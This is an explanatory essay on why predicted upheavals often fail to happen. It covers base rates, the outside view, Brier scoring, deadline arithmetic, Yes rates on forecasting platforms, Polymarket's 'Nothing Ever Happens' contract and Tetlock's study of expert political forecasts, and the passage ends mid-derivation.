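# Why predicted upheavals so often fail to happen: base rates, the status quo and forecasts of AI

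## The status-quo argument and the arithmetic behind it

Writers on politics and technology often forecast upheavals, such as a government falling by the summer or a new machine replacing most drivers within five years. Most of these forecasts fail because the event happens long after the stated date or never happens. Proponents of the status-quo argument conclude that forecasters should start by assuming the status quo will last past the deadline, check how often similar changes have happened before, and raise the probability of a change only as far as evidence about the particular case justifies.

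The rule applies to predictions that name both an event and a date. It gives no reason to doubt that wars and pandemics will keep happening. People online often shorten it to "nothing ever happens", which is false as a statement about history. In a 2015 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that disasters do happen, but "almost all specific predictions of major disasters do not come ...", so he was eager to bet against such predictions.

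*Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* (Morendil, 2012) had similarly advised readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, to adopt "a conscious status quo bias". Morendil was competing in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, and took the idea from another competitor, Paul Hewitt, who had noticed that favouring the outcome in which nothing changed was enough to beat most rivals. This evidence is anecdotal, and Hewitt's numbers came from a play-money market and were hard for Morendil to convert into probabilities.

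### The inside view and the outside view

The psychology behind the rule is older. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. One is information about the single case, such as what a publisher knows about a new novel's author, style and plot. The other is a base rate, a record of how often events of a given kind have happened or how cases of that kind have turned out, such as the sales of novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky thought that neglecting base rates was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

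Kahneman and Tversky's main example was planning. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so the plan looks sound. But suppose ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of delaying the building. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the project will still finish late about four times in ten. Their remedy was to stop listing mishaps and ask how long such projects usually take. The same multiplication applies to a predicted upheaval that needs several things to go right. If five independent steps each have a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 17%.

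In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) gave the two approaches the names still used for them, the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view judges a case by its own details and causes, while one taking the outside view judges it by how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out.

Neither work told forecasters to throw away what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step procedure: choose a reference class, find the spread of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate, judge how predictable such outcomes are, and then pull the estimate towards the class average. In symbols,

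corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turned that 80% into a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor with no ability to tell good sellers from bad has a ρ of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book. The status-quo argument is strongest in fields that resemble this last case, where experts' impressions carry little information about what will happen.

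Kahneman and Tversky accepted the obvious objection that a forecaster who follows the procedure will almost never predict anything exceptional. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly flagging many ordinary cases, and that in most situations the catches don't justify the false alarms. This reply is weaker for disasters, where one miss can do more harm than a hundred false alarms. Even then, it is sensible to prepare for an event with a 3% chance without calling it likely. They also conceded that nobody had systematically tested the procedure, and that for some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukaemia, there are hardly any comparable past cases to consult.

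### Levels, trends and named changes

"Things will stay as they are" can mean that current levels will persist, that current trends will continue, or that any one named change is unlikely. People who invoke the status quo switch between these claims, but evidence for one gives little support to the others.

A forecaster who believes that levels persist makes a no-change forecast, such as that the candidate will still be a candidate or that next month's price will be the same as today's. A forecaster who believes that trends persist makes a trend forecast, which assumes that change will continue at its recent rate. The two can conflict. In 2012 the Good Judgment Project asked whether the United Nations' count of registered Syrian refugees would pass 250,000 before April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Several of Morendil's team-mates put the chance at only 75%, and the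 count reached the mark six months before the deadline. Anyone who took "favour the status quo" to mean that the count would stay the same would have done far worse than those team-mates. Experts also seem to foresee continuing trends most easily. *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight* compared Finnish drug experts' forecasts with later events and found that they predicted continuing trends, such as rising drug use, more successfully than shifts in the popularity of particular groups of drugs.

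The claim about named changes is different again, because each named change can be unlikely even when upheaval is constant. Suppose the world faces twenty possible shocks next year, independent of one another, each with a 5% chance. A prediction that a particular one will happen has a 95% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Caplan's own bets show how easily the claims are confused. In 2009, after large Democratic victories, Caplan bet that Republicans would win back a branch of the federal government by 2017, and won in 2010. In 2013 he bet that US unemployment would fall below 5% by 2033. Both were bets that something would change. A forecast of no change would have lost the first bet, and so would a forecast that extended the Democrats' recent gains. Caplan relied instead on a return to the long-run average after an unusual spell.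 He described this as going with long-run trends over the latest news and called it the outside view, whereas Kahneman and Lovallo had placed the extrapolation of current trends under the inside view. LessWrong's *Inside Outside View* notes that the term "outside view" is now used well beyond its original meaning, so it is worth asking anyone who appeals to it which past cases they have counted.

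### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments need a way to reward people who put high probabilities on things that happen and low ones on things that do not. The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, illustrate it with the question of whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose office by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gives that a 40% chance scores (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 if Assad stays and (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 if he goes. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Some researchers add the squared gaps for Yes and for No, which doubles every figure.)

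The score explains much of the appeal of betting on the status quo. Take a hundred questions about possible upheavals, five of which happen:

| Forecaster's method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.25 |
| 0% on every question | 0.05 |
| 5% on every question | 0.0475 |
| 50% on ten suspicious cases, of which five happen, and 0% on the rest | 0.025 |

A forecaster who rules out every upheaval without reading about any of them gets a score that looks excellent next to the coin-flipper's. A forecaster skilled enough to narrow a hundred cases to ten improves on that score by only 0.025. The score also differs little between forecasts of 0% and 5%, though that difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy insurance.

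Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, has a similar limitation. The forecaster who answers 5% to all hundred questions is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify the five events that will happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) makes the related criticism that calibration can penalise useful forecasting. A good record earned by always expecting no change is therefore evidence that changes were rare among the questions, but only weak evidence that the forecaster would notice one coming.

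### What a deadline does to a probability

Many predictions of upheaval go wrong on the date alone. If an event has the same chance h of happening in each year, given that it has not happened yet, then the chance that it happens within t years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

The term in brackets is the chance that the event does not happen in a given year, and raising it to the power t gives the chance that it does not happen in t years. An event with a 10% chance over ten years has a yearly chance of about 1%. The table also includes an event with a 50% chance of happening within the decade.

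| Time allowed | Event with a 10% chance in ten years | Event with a 50% chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 10% | 50% |
| Five years | 5.1% | 29% |
| One year | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| Three months | 0.3% | 1.7% |

A person who believes a regime is quite likely to fall within ten years may still need to put the chance of it falling in the next three months below 2%. Forecasters who answer 50% because the arguments for and against the regime's survival seem about equally strong have ignored the deadline.

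The formula depends on h staying constant, and often it doesn't. *Decay Functions*, a blog post about an automated forecasting system, treats a constant chance as the cautious default. The system uses a rising chance for negotiations, and a falling one where long stability is a sign that a situation will hold. The chance can also jump. Assad was still in office at the end of 2016 and for years afterwards, and a low quarterly figure served forecasters well for most of that time. In late November 2024 rebels overran Aleppo. On 2 December a user of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked when Assad would flee or cease to be president, and the question closed six days later because he had fallen. A forecaster still using the previous decade's average rate that week would have given his fall a very low probability.

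### Moving off the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step that a piece of evidence justifies. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the change is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if the change is not coming)

One of Morendil's tournament questions was whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for the French presidency before 10 April 2012. Politicians who launch a presidential campaign seldom drop out before the vote, so Morendil started with a low probability. Le Pen's party, the National Front, was reporting trouble collecting the endorsements that French law requires, which was evidence for a change. But the party reported such trouble regularly, and only in 1981 had that trouble kept its candidate off the ballot.

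Suppose, for illustration, that the starting chance is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and that the party would complain of missing endorsements 90% of the time if it were really going to fall short and 60% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so the complaint moves the odds to 1.5 to 19, a chance of about 7%. The rise is small because the party would probably have complained anyway. Le Pen did stay in the race. A piece of news ten times as likely in a year when the candidate fails as in a year when she doesn't would move the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. Even with evidence that strong, failure is still less likely than not, and it would take a ratio above 19 to change that.

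People do not use base rates by instinct. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky gave participants personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer. One group was told that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the other that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times higher in the second group. Participants largely ignored the mix and judged by how much each sketch sounded like an engineer.

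### Choosing the reference class

Everything so far takes the starting figure as given, but that figure is often the main point of dispute. Beck, a forecaster at the prediction platform Metaculus, gives the example of estimating, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the chance that annual US inflation would exceed 5%. It had done so in 15 of the previous 73 years, or about 20%, but in none of the previous 30. Beck adds that a base rate of zero is rarely sensible. One standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with inflation above 5% and one without, which turns 0 out of 30 into 1 out of 32, or about 3%. The estimate is still about 3% or about 20% depending on the period used, and more arithmetic can't settle which period to use.

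The problem has been familiar since at least 1876, when the logician John Venn pointed out that any event belongs to indefinitely many classes. Venn preferred a narrow class, because its members resemble the case at hand, but a class that is too narrow contains too few cases to count. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off for a new book, which could be compared with the author's earlier books, with books on the topic or with hardcover novels in general. They suggested that changing the question sometimes helps. For example, a forecaster who can't compare the costs of two unlike projects can still compare the percentages by which such projects overrun their budgets. According to Mellers and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to consider several reference classes before turning to the details of the case. Considering several classes at least shows forecasters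 how much the answer depends on which class they choose.

Inflation did surge after the pandemic, and Beck admits he stuck too closely to the base rate. His test for departing from it is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, but people who predict upheavals nearly always think this has happened. Beck advises keeping the base rate in doubtful cases. That is a reasonable default, but it guarantees some badly wrong forecasts when conditions have changed.

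Caplan ran into the same difficulty with AI. ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm, and in January 2023, in *AI Bet!*, he put the base rate of new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more, but gave no count. He bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn As on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Caplan had won all 24 of his earlier bets, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. About three months after the bet, the next model, GPT-4, got an A on the same midterm. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He may instead have used the wrong base rate. How often inventions disappoint their promoters has some bearing on whether AI will transform the economy, but much less on how quickly successive models improve at exams. Earlier models' scores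 are the natural basis for predicting that.

A single case, whether a failure like this one or a success, does not settle whether the outside view works. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the outside view had been spectacularly accurate about one of his own projects, which is his best-known example, but he called that a fluke. He wrote that the general case for the outside view holds only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

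Specific predictions may fail so often for several reasons at once. Many changes need the consent of several people or bodies, any one of which can block them. Journalists and writers of forecasting questions pick dramatic possibilities, so the public doesn't hear about a fair sample of the changes that might happen. Deadlines are short compared with the time that institutions and industries take to change. Forecasters can gain from boldness, and *Delusions of Success*, a comment on an article by Lovallo and Kahneman, describes the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. People who believe a warning may also act to prevent what it predicts.

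## Why most questions on forecasting platforms resolve No

Forecasting platforms publish thousands of predictions with deadlines and record what happened, so their records show directly how often predicted changes fail to happen. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade with real money. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so traders read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. Manifold works the same way with play money. Metaculus users state probabilities instead of trading, and earn reputation points for accuracy. Once the outcome is clear, the platform settles, or "resolves", the question as Yes or No.

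Most questions on forecasting platforms resolve No, but the share varies between samples. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested an AI forecaster on 200 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that gathers questions from several platforms, and only about 12% of them had resolved Yes. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used a far larger sample from Manifold and found that 42% of questions about events outside the question-writer's own life resolved Yes. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) found Yes rates between these two for Metaculus questions whose deadlines had passed by August 2024.

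| Sample | Questions | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (Murphy) | 126 | 11% |
| Metaculus (Murphy) | 20 | 15% |
| Manifold (Murphy) | 44 | 18% |
| Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, spring 2025 (Murphy) | 113 | 22% |
| Metaculus, event could happen any day before the deadline (Hoga and Lehmann) | 798 | 26% |
| Metaculus, outcome due on a fixed date (Hoga and Lehmann) | 775 | 31% |
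| Manifold, outside events (Chen and colleagues) | 6,272 | 42% |
| Manifold, "Will I ...?" questions (Chen and colleagues) | 6,150 | 45% |

The smallest samples deserve little weight. Murphy's 15% for Metaculus comes from three Yes results out of 20, and two more would have raised it to 25%. But chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two Manifold samples. In one, eight of 44 questions (18%) resolved Yes, and in the other, more than 40% of several thousand did.

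### Why the Yes rates differ so much

Part of that gap probably comes from when the questions were sampled. Murphy used questions that were still open on 26 October or 9 November 2025, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all the markets that Manifold users had created over several years. A snapshot of open questions leaves out those that resolved Yes quickly. Suppose 100 questions open in January with a deadline in December, and 40 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year. By the start of July, 20 have happened and those questions have closed. Of the 80 questions still open, only 20, or 25%, will resolve Yes.

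A later filter had the opposite effect, favouring questions that resolved Yes. Murphy kept only questions that had resolved by 10 April 2026, about 100 of the 250 that ForecastBench had taken from the platforms on each date. A question about whether a leader will fall by the end of 2026 passes this filter if the leader falls in February, but not if the leader is still in office in April. Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early bias", and they left out every question whose deadline had not passed. Without the filter, the Yes rate in Murphy's sample might have been even lower.

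Platforms also split single events into many questions. Murphy's example is a Polymarket page on what price Bitcoin will hit in May, with a separate contract for each price level. An election with eight candidates can likewise produce eight questions, seven of which must resolve No. The Yes rate is then 12.5% whether or not the incumbent wins.

A question's wording determines whether Yes means change or the status quo. ForecastBench generates some questions automatically, and Murphy's sample included 20 that asked whether a vaccine for some disease would exist within a few months. None resolved Yes. Another 20 asked whether conflict in a country would rise to more than ten times its recent average, and none of those resolved Yes either, while five of the 20 that asked about any increase did. In the questions about whether a swimmer would still hold a world record, Yes meant no change, and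 all five resolved Yes.

The 42% from Manifold also depends on which markets were counted. Chen and colleagues included only markets with at least two traders and chose their creation dates to match those of the "Will I ...?" markets. Their outside events included elections, sports, technology releases and milestones on the platform itself. A question about whether a team will beat an evenly matched opponent resolves Yes half the time without anything unusual happening. A turbulent year can also raise the rate, as 2020 did on Metaculus when Covid-19 arrived.

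### A low Yes rate is not a record of mistakes

Forecasters may have expected most of these questions to resolve No, and we can check this with Murphy's 200 questions. Answering 12% to every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.106, and answering 0% would have given 0.12. The platforms' own prices and crowd forecasts did better, scoring about 0.034 after conversion from the index that Murphy reports. The crowd knew that most of the events would not happen and had a good idea of which ones would, so telling it that most questions resolve No would not have improved its forecasts.

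Murphy also cites an experiment in which Pratt and colleagues tried several forecasting techniques on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They attributed the model's apparent accuracy to its tendency to favour No, which happened to match how rarely the events occurred.

### Whether prices are too high

A researcher has to compare prices with outcomes to show that people overrate change. Manifold's outside-event markets opened at an average of 49.4%, mainly because nine in ten started at the site's default of 50%. Traders began pulling prices down on the first day, and the average final price was 42.8%, only 0.9 percentage points above the actual Yes rate. Final prices reflect late news, so they are a weaker test of forecasts made months ahead. An average can also hide errors that cancel out, such as unlikely events priced too high and likely ones priced too low.

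Chen and colleagues found a larger error in markets that people opened about their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday, where final prices were 4.4 points too high. Other traders took the outside view on elections and product launches but largely failed to do so on a person's plans, even in markets where that person never traded. Markets about outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, were not overpriced. So the overpricing on Manifold seems to come more from believing people's plans too readily than from a general tendency to expect dramatic events.

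Evidence from the real-money exchanges is more mixed. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus examined 5,703 resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that could have informed a decision. It compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. More heavily traded markets were more accurate only among those that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, and accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. The calibration measure shows the size of the gap between prices and outcomes but not its direction, so it doesn't establish whether traders expect too much change.

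Polymarket's contracts on infectious disease show overpricing more clearly, because some of the outcomes traders paid for were impossible. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, examined 16 weekly contracts on the cumulative rate of flu hospitalisations in the United States. A cumulative rate cannot fall, but in the first contract traders put 7.84% of the probability on values below the latest official figure. That share soon dropped to around 1% but never reached zero. For measles, a simple statistical model using only past case counts beat the traders in every month of the study. The flu contracts attracted only $15,000 to $25,000 of trading in an average week, so traders could make little money by correcting the errors.

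### The longshot bias and the cost of waiting

Gamblers have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes, a pattern economists call the longshot bias. Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often* describes a study of horse racing in which bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, while random bets lost 23%. The article also lists Polymarket prices from 2025 that look silly, including a 4% chance that Canada would become the 51st American state by the end of the year. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same bias in prediction markets, especially in contracts with longer to run.

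Forgone interest can explain part of that last finding. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within a year, and a savings account pays 4%. A No contract will be worth 97 cents on average at the end of the year, so to match the savings account, a trader should pay no more than 97 ÷ 1.04, or about 93.3 cents, for it today. Yes can therefore trade at 6.7 cents, more than double the true chance, if some traders are willing to overpay for it, because others would expect to earn no more by betting against them than by leaving their money in the savings account. This mispricing shrinks as the deadline approaches, and it largely disappears if the exchange pays interest on the stake.

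The same sum limits what people can earn by always betting No. Blockworks reports that one Polymarket trader made about $2.1 million by betting No on "seemingly everything". That trader came to public attention by winning, so the story gives no idea of how others did with the same method. What matters is the price paid. Suppose a trader buys No at 95 cents on a hundred questions, at a total cost of $95:

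| Questions that resolve Yes | Payout | Result before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $97 | gain of 2.1% |
| 5 | $95 | nothing |
| 7 | $93 | loss of 2.1% |

In the last row, the trader is right 93 times out of 100 and still loses money. In the first row, fees of 1% of the stake would take nearly half the profit, and if the contracts ran for a year, the savings account would have paid more. A trader who can repeat the bet every month does much better. But many bets can lose at once, because one war or epidemic can make contracts that seem unrelated resolve Yes in the same week.

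Asterisk describes such a loss on one of Kalshi's early Covid contracts, which was on whether Germany would record more than 35,000 cases for a week in late December 2021. The contract traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes. That result doesn't prove that the price was wrong, since about one in 33 events priced at 3% should happen. But a trader who had bought No at 97 cents would have needed more than 30 wins at that price to recover the money. Traders can also anticipate an event well before sceptical experts do. In June 2025 they put a 58% chance on American strikes against Iran's nuclear programme within the week, while many Middle East specialists were dismissing the prospect.

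### Why an impatient forecaster overstates change

Hoga and Lehmann suggest why forecasts of change might be too high even when forecasters aren't gullible. Suppose the question is whether a government will fall before the end of December. If it falls in March, the platform resolves the question then, and forecasters who gave a fall a high chance collect their points immediately. Forecasters who expected the government to survive have to wait until the end of the year. A forecaster who cares more about points now than points later will therefore give extra weight to the possibility of an early fall.

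The size of the distortion follows from the Brier score. Let E be the true probability that the event happens by the deadline, q the probability that it happens early, and G the forecast. An early score matters 1 + r times as much to the forecaster as one at the deadline, where r is the discount rate. There are three possibilities:

- The event never happens. This has probability 1 − E, and the penalty is G².
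- The event happens late. This has probability E − q, and the penalty is (1 − G)².
- The event happens early. This has probability q, and the penalty is (1 − G)², which the forecaster feels 1 + r times as strongly.

Adding these up gives the expected penalty as the forecaster feels it:

(1 − E) × G² + (E + qr) × (1 − G)²

A patient forecaster has r = 0 and minimises this by stating the true probability, G = E. For an impatient one the minimum lies at

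G = (E + qr) / (1 + qr)

Suppose the true chance is 10%, most of it early, so that E = 0.10 and q = 0.08. Suppose also that the forecaster values early points 1.5 times as much as late ones, so that r = 0.5. Then qr = 0.04 and G = 0.14 / 1.04, so the forecaster's best answer is about 13.5%, which is higher than the true chance.

The bias reverses when someone asks the question the other way round. The question "Will the government still be in office at the end of December?" can resolve early only as No, so the impatient forecaster states too low a probability, which again exaggerates the chance that the government falls.

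Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern on Metaculus. They sorted 2,005 questions by hand into those with a fixed date, such as who would control the Senate after an election, those that could resolve early only if the event happened, those that could resolve early only if it was ruled out, and ambiguous cases. When the forecast was 25%, events with a fixed date happened 23.2% of the time and events that could come early happened 17.1% of the time. One group had far more questions about elections, and the other had more about geopolitics and technology. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann weighted the forecasts to balance the topics and when they compared each of 202 active forecasters' records on the two kinds of question. For an event with a true chance of 30%, the average forecast was 32.9% if the date was fixed and 36.4% if the event could come early. At a true chance of 70%, the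 average forecast for events that could come early was 79%.

The effect is smaller for unlikely events, which matter most to the status-quo argument. At a true chance of 10%, the fitted equation gives an average forecast of about 14% for events with fixed dates and 15% for events that could come early. Most of the overestimate comes from forecasters' general habit of shading their forecasts towards 50% rather than from timing, though a straight-line fit is least reliable near the ends of the scale.

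Impatience may not be the cause. In the worked example, moving from an honest 10% to 13.5% cuts the expected penalty, as the forecaster feels it, by only about 1%. The typical forecast in the study looked about four months ahead, and few people can be so eager for reputation points that they would value them 50% more for arriving a few months sooner. Hoga and Lehmann doubt that an ordinary thinking error is the cause, because Metaculus forecasts were too low on the reversed questions and they find it implausible that such an error would switch direction with the wording. The reversed questions rule out a simple fondness for saying Yes, but not a tendency to expect too much upheaval, which would make people overestimate the chance that a government falls and underestimate the chance that it survives. In either case, a stated chance that an upheaval will happen before a deadline is probably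 too high, by a few percentage points in the middle of the scale and less near the bottom.

### The "Nothing Ever Happens" contract

The slogan "nothing ever happens" became popular as a joke about alarming headlines that lead nowhere, and Polymarket turned it into something people could bet on. Blockworks mentions an early monthly version, which in 2025 gave a 78% chance that nothing would happen in May. The larger annual version, Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), opened on 6 January 2026. It resolves Yes, meaning that nothing happened, unless at least one of 13 conditions comes true by 31 December:

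1. Donald Trump ceases to be president.
2. China invades Taiwan.
3. Xi Jinping leaves power.
4. The United States invades Iran.
5. The Iranian regime falls.
6. Bitcoin rises to $1 million or drops to $10,000.
7. Jeffrey Epstein turns out to be alive.
8. Republicans hold the presidency and both houses of Congress, with a supermajority in the Senate.
9. Russia invades a NATO country.
10. Trump acquires Greenland.
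11. An earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or more strikes.
12. A volcano erupts with a force of at least 6 on the standard eight-point index.
13. A meteor strikes with the energy of at least 250 kilotons of TNT.

Orrery's *Nothing Ever Happens* page, which tracks the contract, shows a price of 62% on 18 May, down six points in a week, so the price around 11 May was 68%. At 68%, traders saw a 32% chance that at least one condition would come true. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, each would have a probability p that satisfies

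(1 − p)¹³ = 0.68

which gives p of about 2.9%.

The items were not equally likely. Five earthquakes of magnitude 9.0 or more have struck since 1900, which suggests a chance of about 2.5% for the rest of the year, while the chance of Epstein's return is near zero. Much of the risk probably lay in Iran. Traders on a separate Polymarket contract, *Will the U.S. invade Iran before 2027?*, at one point put the chance of an invasion at 18%. If that figure held when the annual contract stood at 68%, the chance that at least one of the other twelve conditions would be met was about 17%, or about 1.5% for each. The conditions were also linked, since an invasion would have made the fall of the Iranian regime more likely. When events tend to happen together, each can be more likely without raising the overall risk.

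The price was only a rough estimate of the probability in any case. Orrery recorded only about $200 of trading in the day before its May reading, and a five-cent gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Anyone who bet on nothing happening also had to wait until the end of December to collect. At 4% interest, a 68-cent price would therefore be consistent with a true chance of nearly 70%.

By late August the price had climbed to 82%. The shorter time remaining is enough to explain the rise. If the daily risk had stayed the same since 11 May, when 234 days remained, the chance of getting through the roughly 125 days left in late August would have been 0.68^(125/234), or about 81%. The same calculation gives about 96% for early December, provided that none of the conditions has come true. One of them was ruled out in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Grigera Naón (2026), in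 *Prediction markets had a great election night*, notes that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had correctly favoured that result, which shows that traders can foresee a large political change when it has a fixed date.

Whether an upheaval counts depends heavily on the contract's wording. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, and according to Asterisk the forecast chance of an American recession that year rose from about 25% to 35%. But the annual contract listed only an invasion of Iran or the fall of its regime. Polymarket's separate Iran contract defines an invasion as a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Iran", which excludes an air campaign of any size. Traders evidently read the annual contract similarly, because its price was 62% in May and 82% in August, and a contract that had already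 failed would have been almost worthless.

A different list of events would have given a different answer. Accrue's *Nothing Ever Happens* page reproduces a "US Strike Edition" of the contract, which would resolve No if the United States struck Iran, Venezuela, Colombia, Mexico or Cuba between the contract's opening and 31 March 2026. Under those terms, the first US strike on Iran after the opening would have counted as something happening. The annual contract could still pay people at the end of December for betting that nothing would happen, even though there was a major war that year.

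## Political experts measured against a forecast of no change

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years measuring how well people who study politics for a living can forecast it. The records of Polymarket and Manifold don't measure this, because anyone can trade on those platforms. Tetlock recruited 284 officials, professors, journalists and other professionals and asked them whether governments would keep power, whether multi-ethnic states would hold together, how fast economies would grow and whether countries would go to war. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

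A typical question had three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Another question might be whether a government would come out of the next election weaker, stronger or in about the same position. Each expert spread ten points over the three outcomes, so eight points on one of them meant an 80% chance. The study ran from 1987 to 2003, and its main questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

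Published counts of the forecasts differ. A widely quoted total is 82,361, but *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000. The larger number probably counts the probabilities of three possible outcomes separately, since a third of it is about 27,450.

### The rules that beat the experts

Tetlock scored the experts against mechanical rules that required no knowledge of politics. The crudest gave each outcome the same chance, like a chimpanzee throwing darts. Others used base rates or trend forecasts, and formal statistical models made fuller use of past data.

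The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing (the "chimpanzee") and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The statistical models beat the experts by a much wider margin. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that both the models and simple trend forecasts beat all the human forecasters on the book's main chart. Because a trend forecast did so well, Tetlock's results are at least as good evidence that trends continue as that levels stay the same.

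Specialists did no better than professionals forecasting outside their own fields, though both groups beat undergraduates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say that the experts' difficulty was in beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They reject the popular but exaggerated summary that experts are no better than chimpanzees.

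The experts also gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and specialists did this more than outsiders, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were also overconfident. Events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

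### Hedgehogs, foxes and fame

Experts' politics hardly affected their accuracy, but their style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea and are confident in it. Foxes draw on many smaller ideas, look for flaws in their own analogies and doubt that politics is very predictable. A hedgehog convinced that ethnic divisions break up states will predict break-ups in many places. A fox will also consider the army, the tax revenue and the neighbours, some of which usually favour the state's survival.

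Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, and LeCompte attributes the gap to the hedgehogs' stronger tendency to overpredict change. Hedgehogs were especially inaccurate on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because people who know more can find more support for a favourite theory. Even the best foxes were much less accurate than the statistical models.

Experts with a higher media profile tended to make less accurate forecasts, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that this is because producers select for confidence. They would rather book a guest who is sure that fundamentalists will stage a coup in Saudi Arabia than one who thinks the monarchy will probably muddle through. Viewers therefore hear more predictions of upheaval than experts as a group would make.

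When Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios, they judged those scenarios more likely, especially if the scenarios involved change. Foxes were more susceptible to this than hedgehogs. Suppose a forecaster considers three routes by which Quebec might leave Canada: a referendum victory, a collapse in constitutional talks and a unilateral declaration. If the forecaster can picture each route vividly and gives each 15%, the total is 45%, which may be far more than they would have given secession before considering the routes. Tetlock found that the probabilities people gave to competing scenarios could add up to well over 100%.

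### Quebec and the Soviet Union

Quebec's secession was one of the upheavals Tetlock asked about. In October 1995 the separatists lost a referendum on independence by about 54,000 votes out of nearly 4.7 million. Quebec was still part of Canada in 2022, when Tetlock's last deadline for the question passed. A no-change forecast would have had a perfect Brier score of zero, since the closeness of the vote doesn't affect the score.

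In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. It dissolved in December 1991, which few Western experts had expected. A no-change forecast, treated as a 0% chance of collapse, scored 1, the worst possible result. The table compares it with less certain forecasts. The last column gives the average score over ten questions, nine of which turn out like Quebec and one like the Soviet Union.

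| Chance given to upheaval | Quebec stays | Soviet Union dissolves | Average, one upheaval in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The tie between 0% and 20% follows from a general rule. If the true chance of upheaval is p and a forecaster states f, the expected Brier score differs from that of a flat 0% by

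f² − 2fp = f × (f − 2p)

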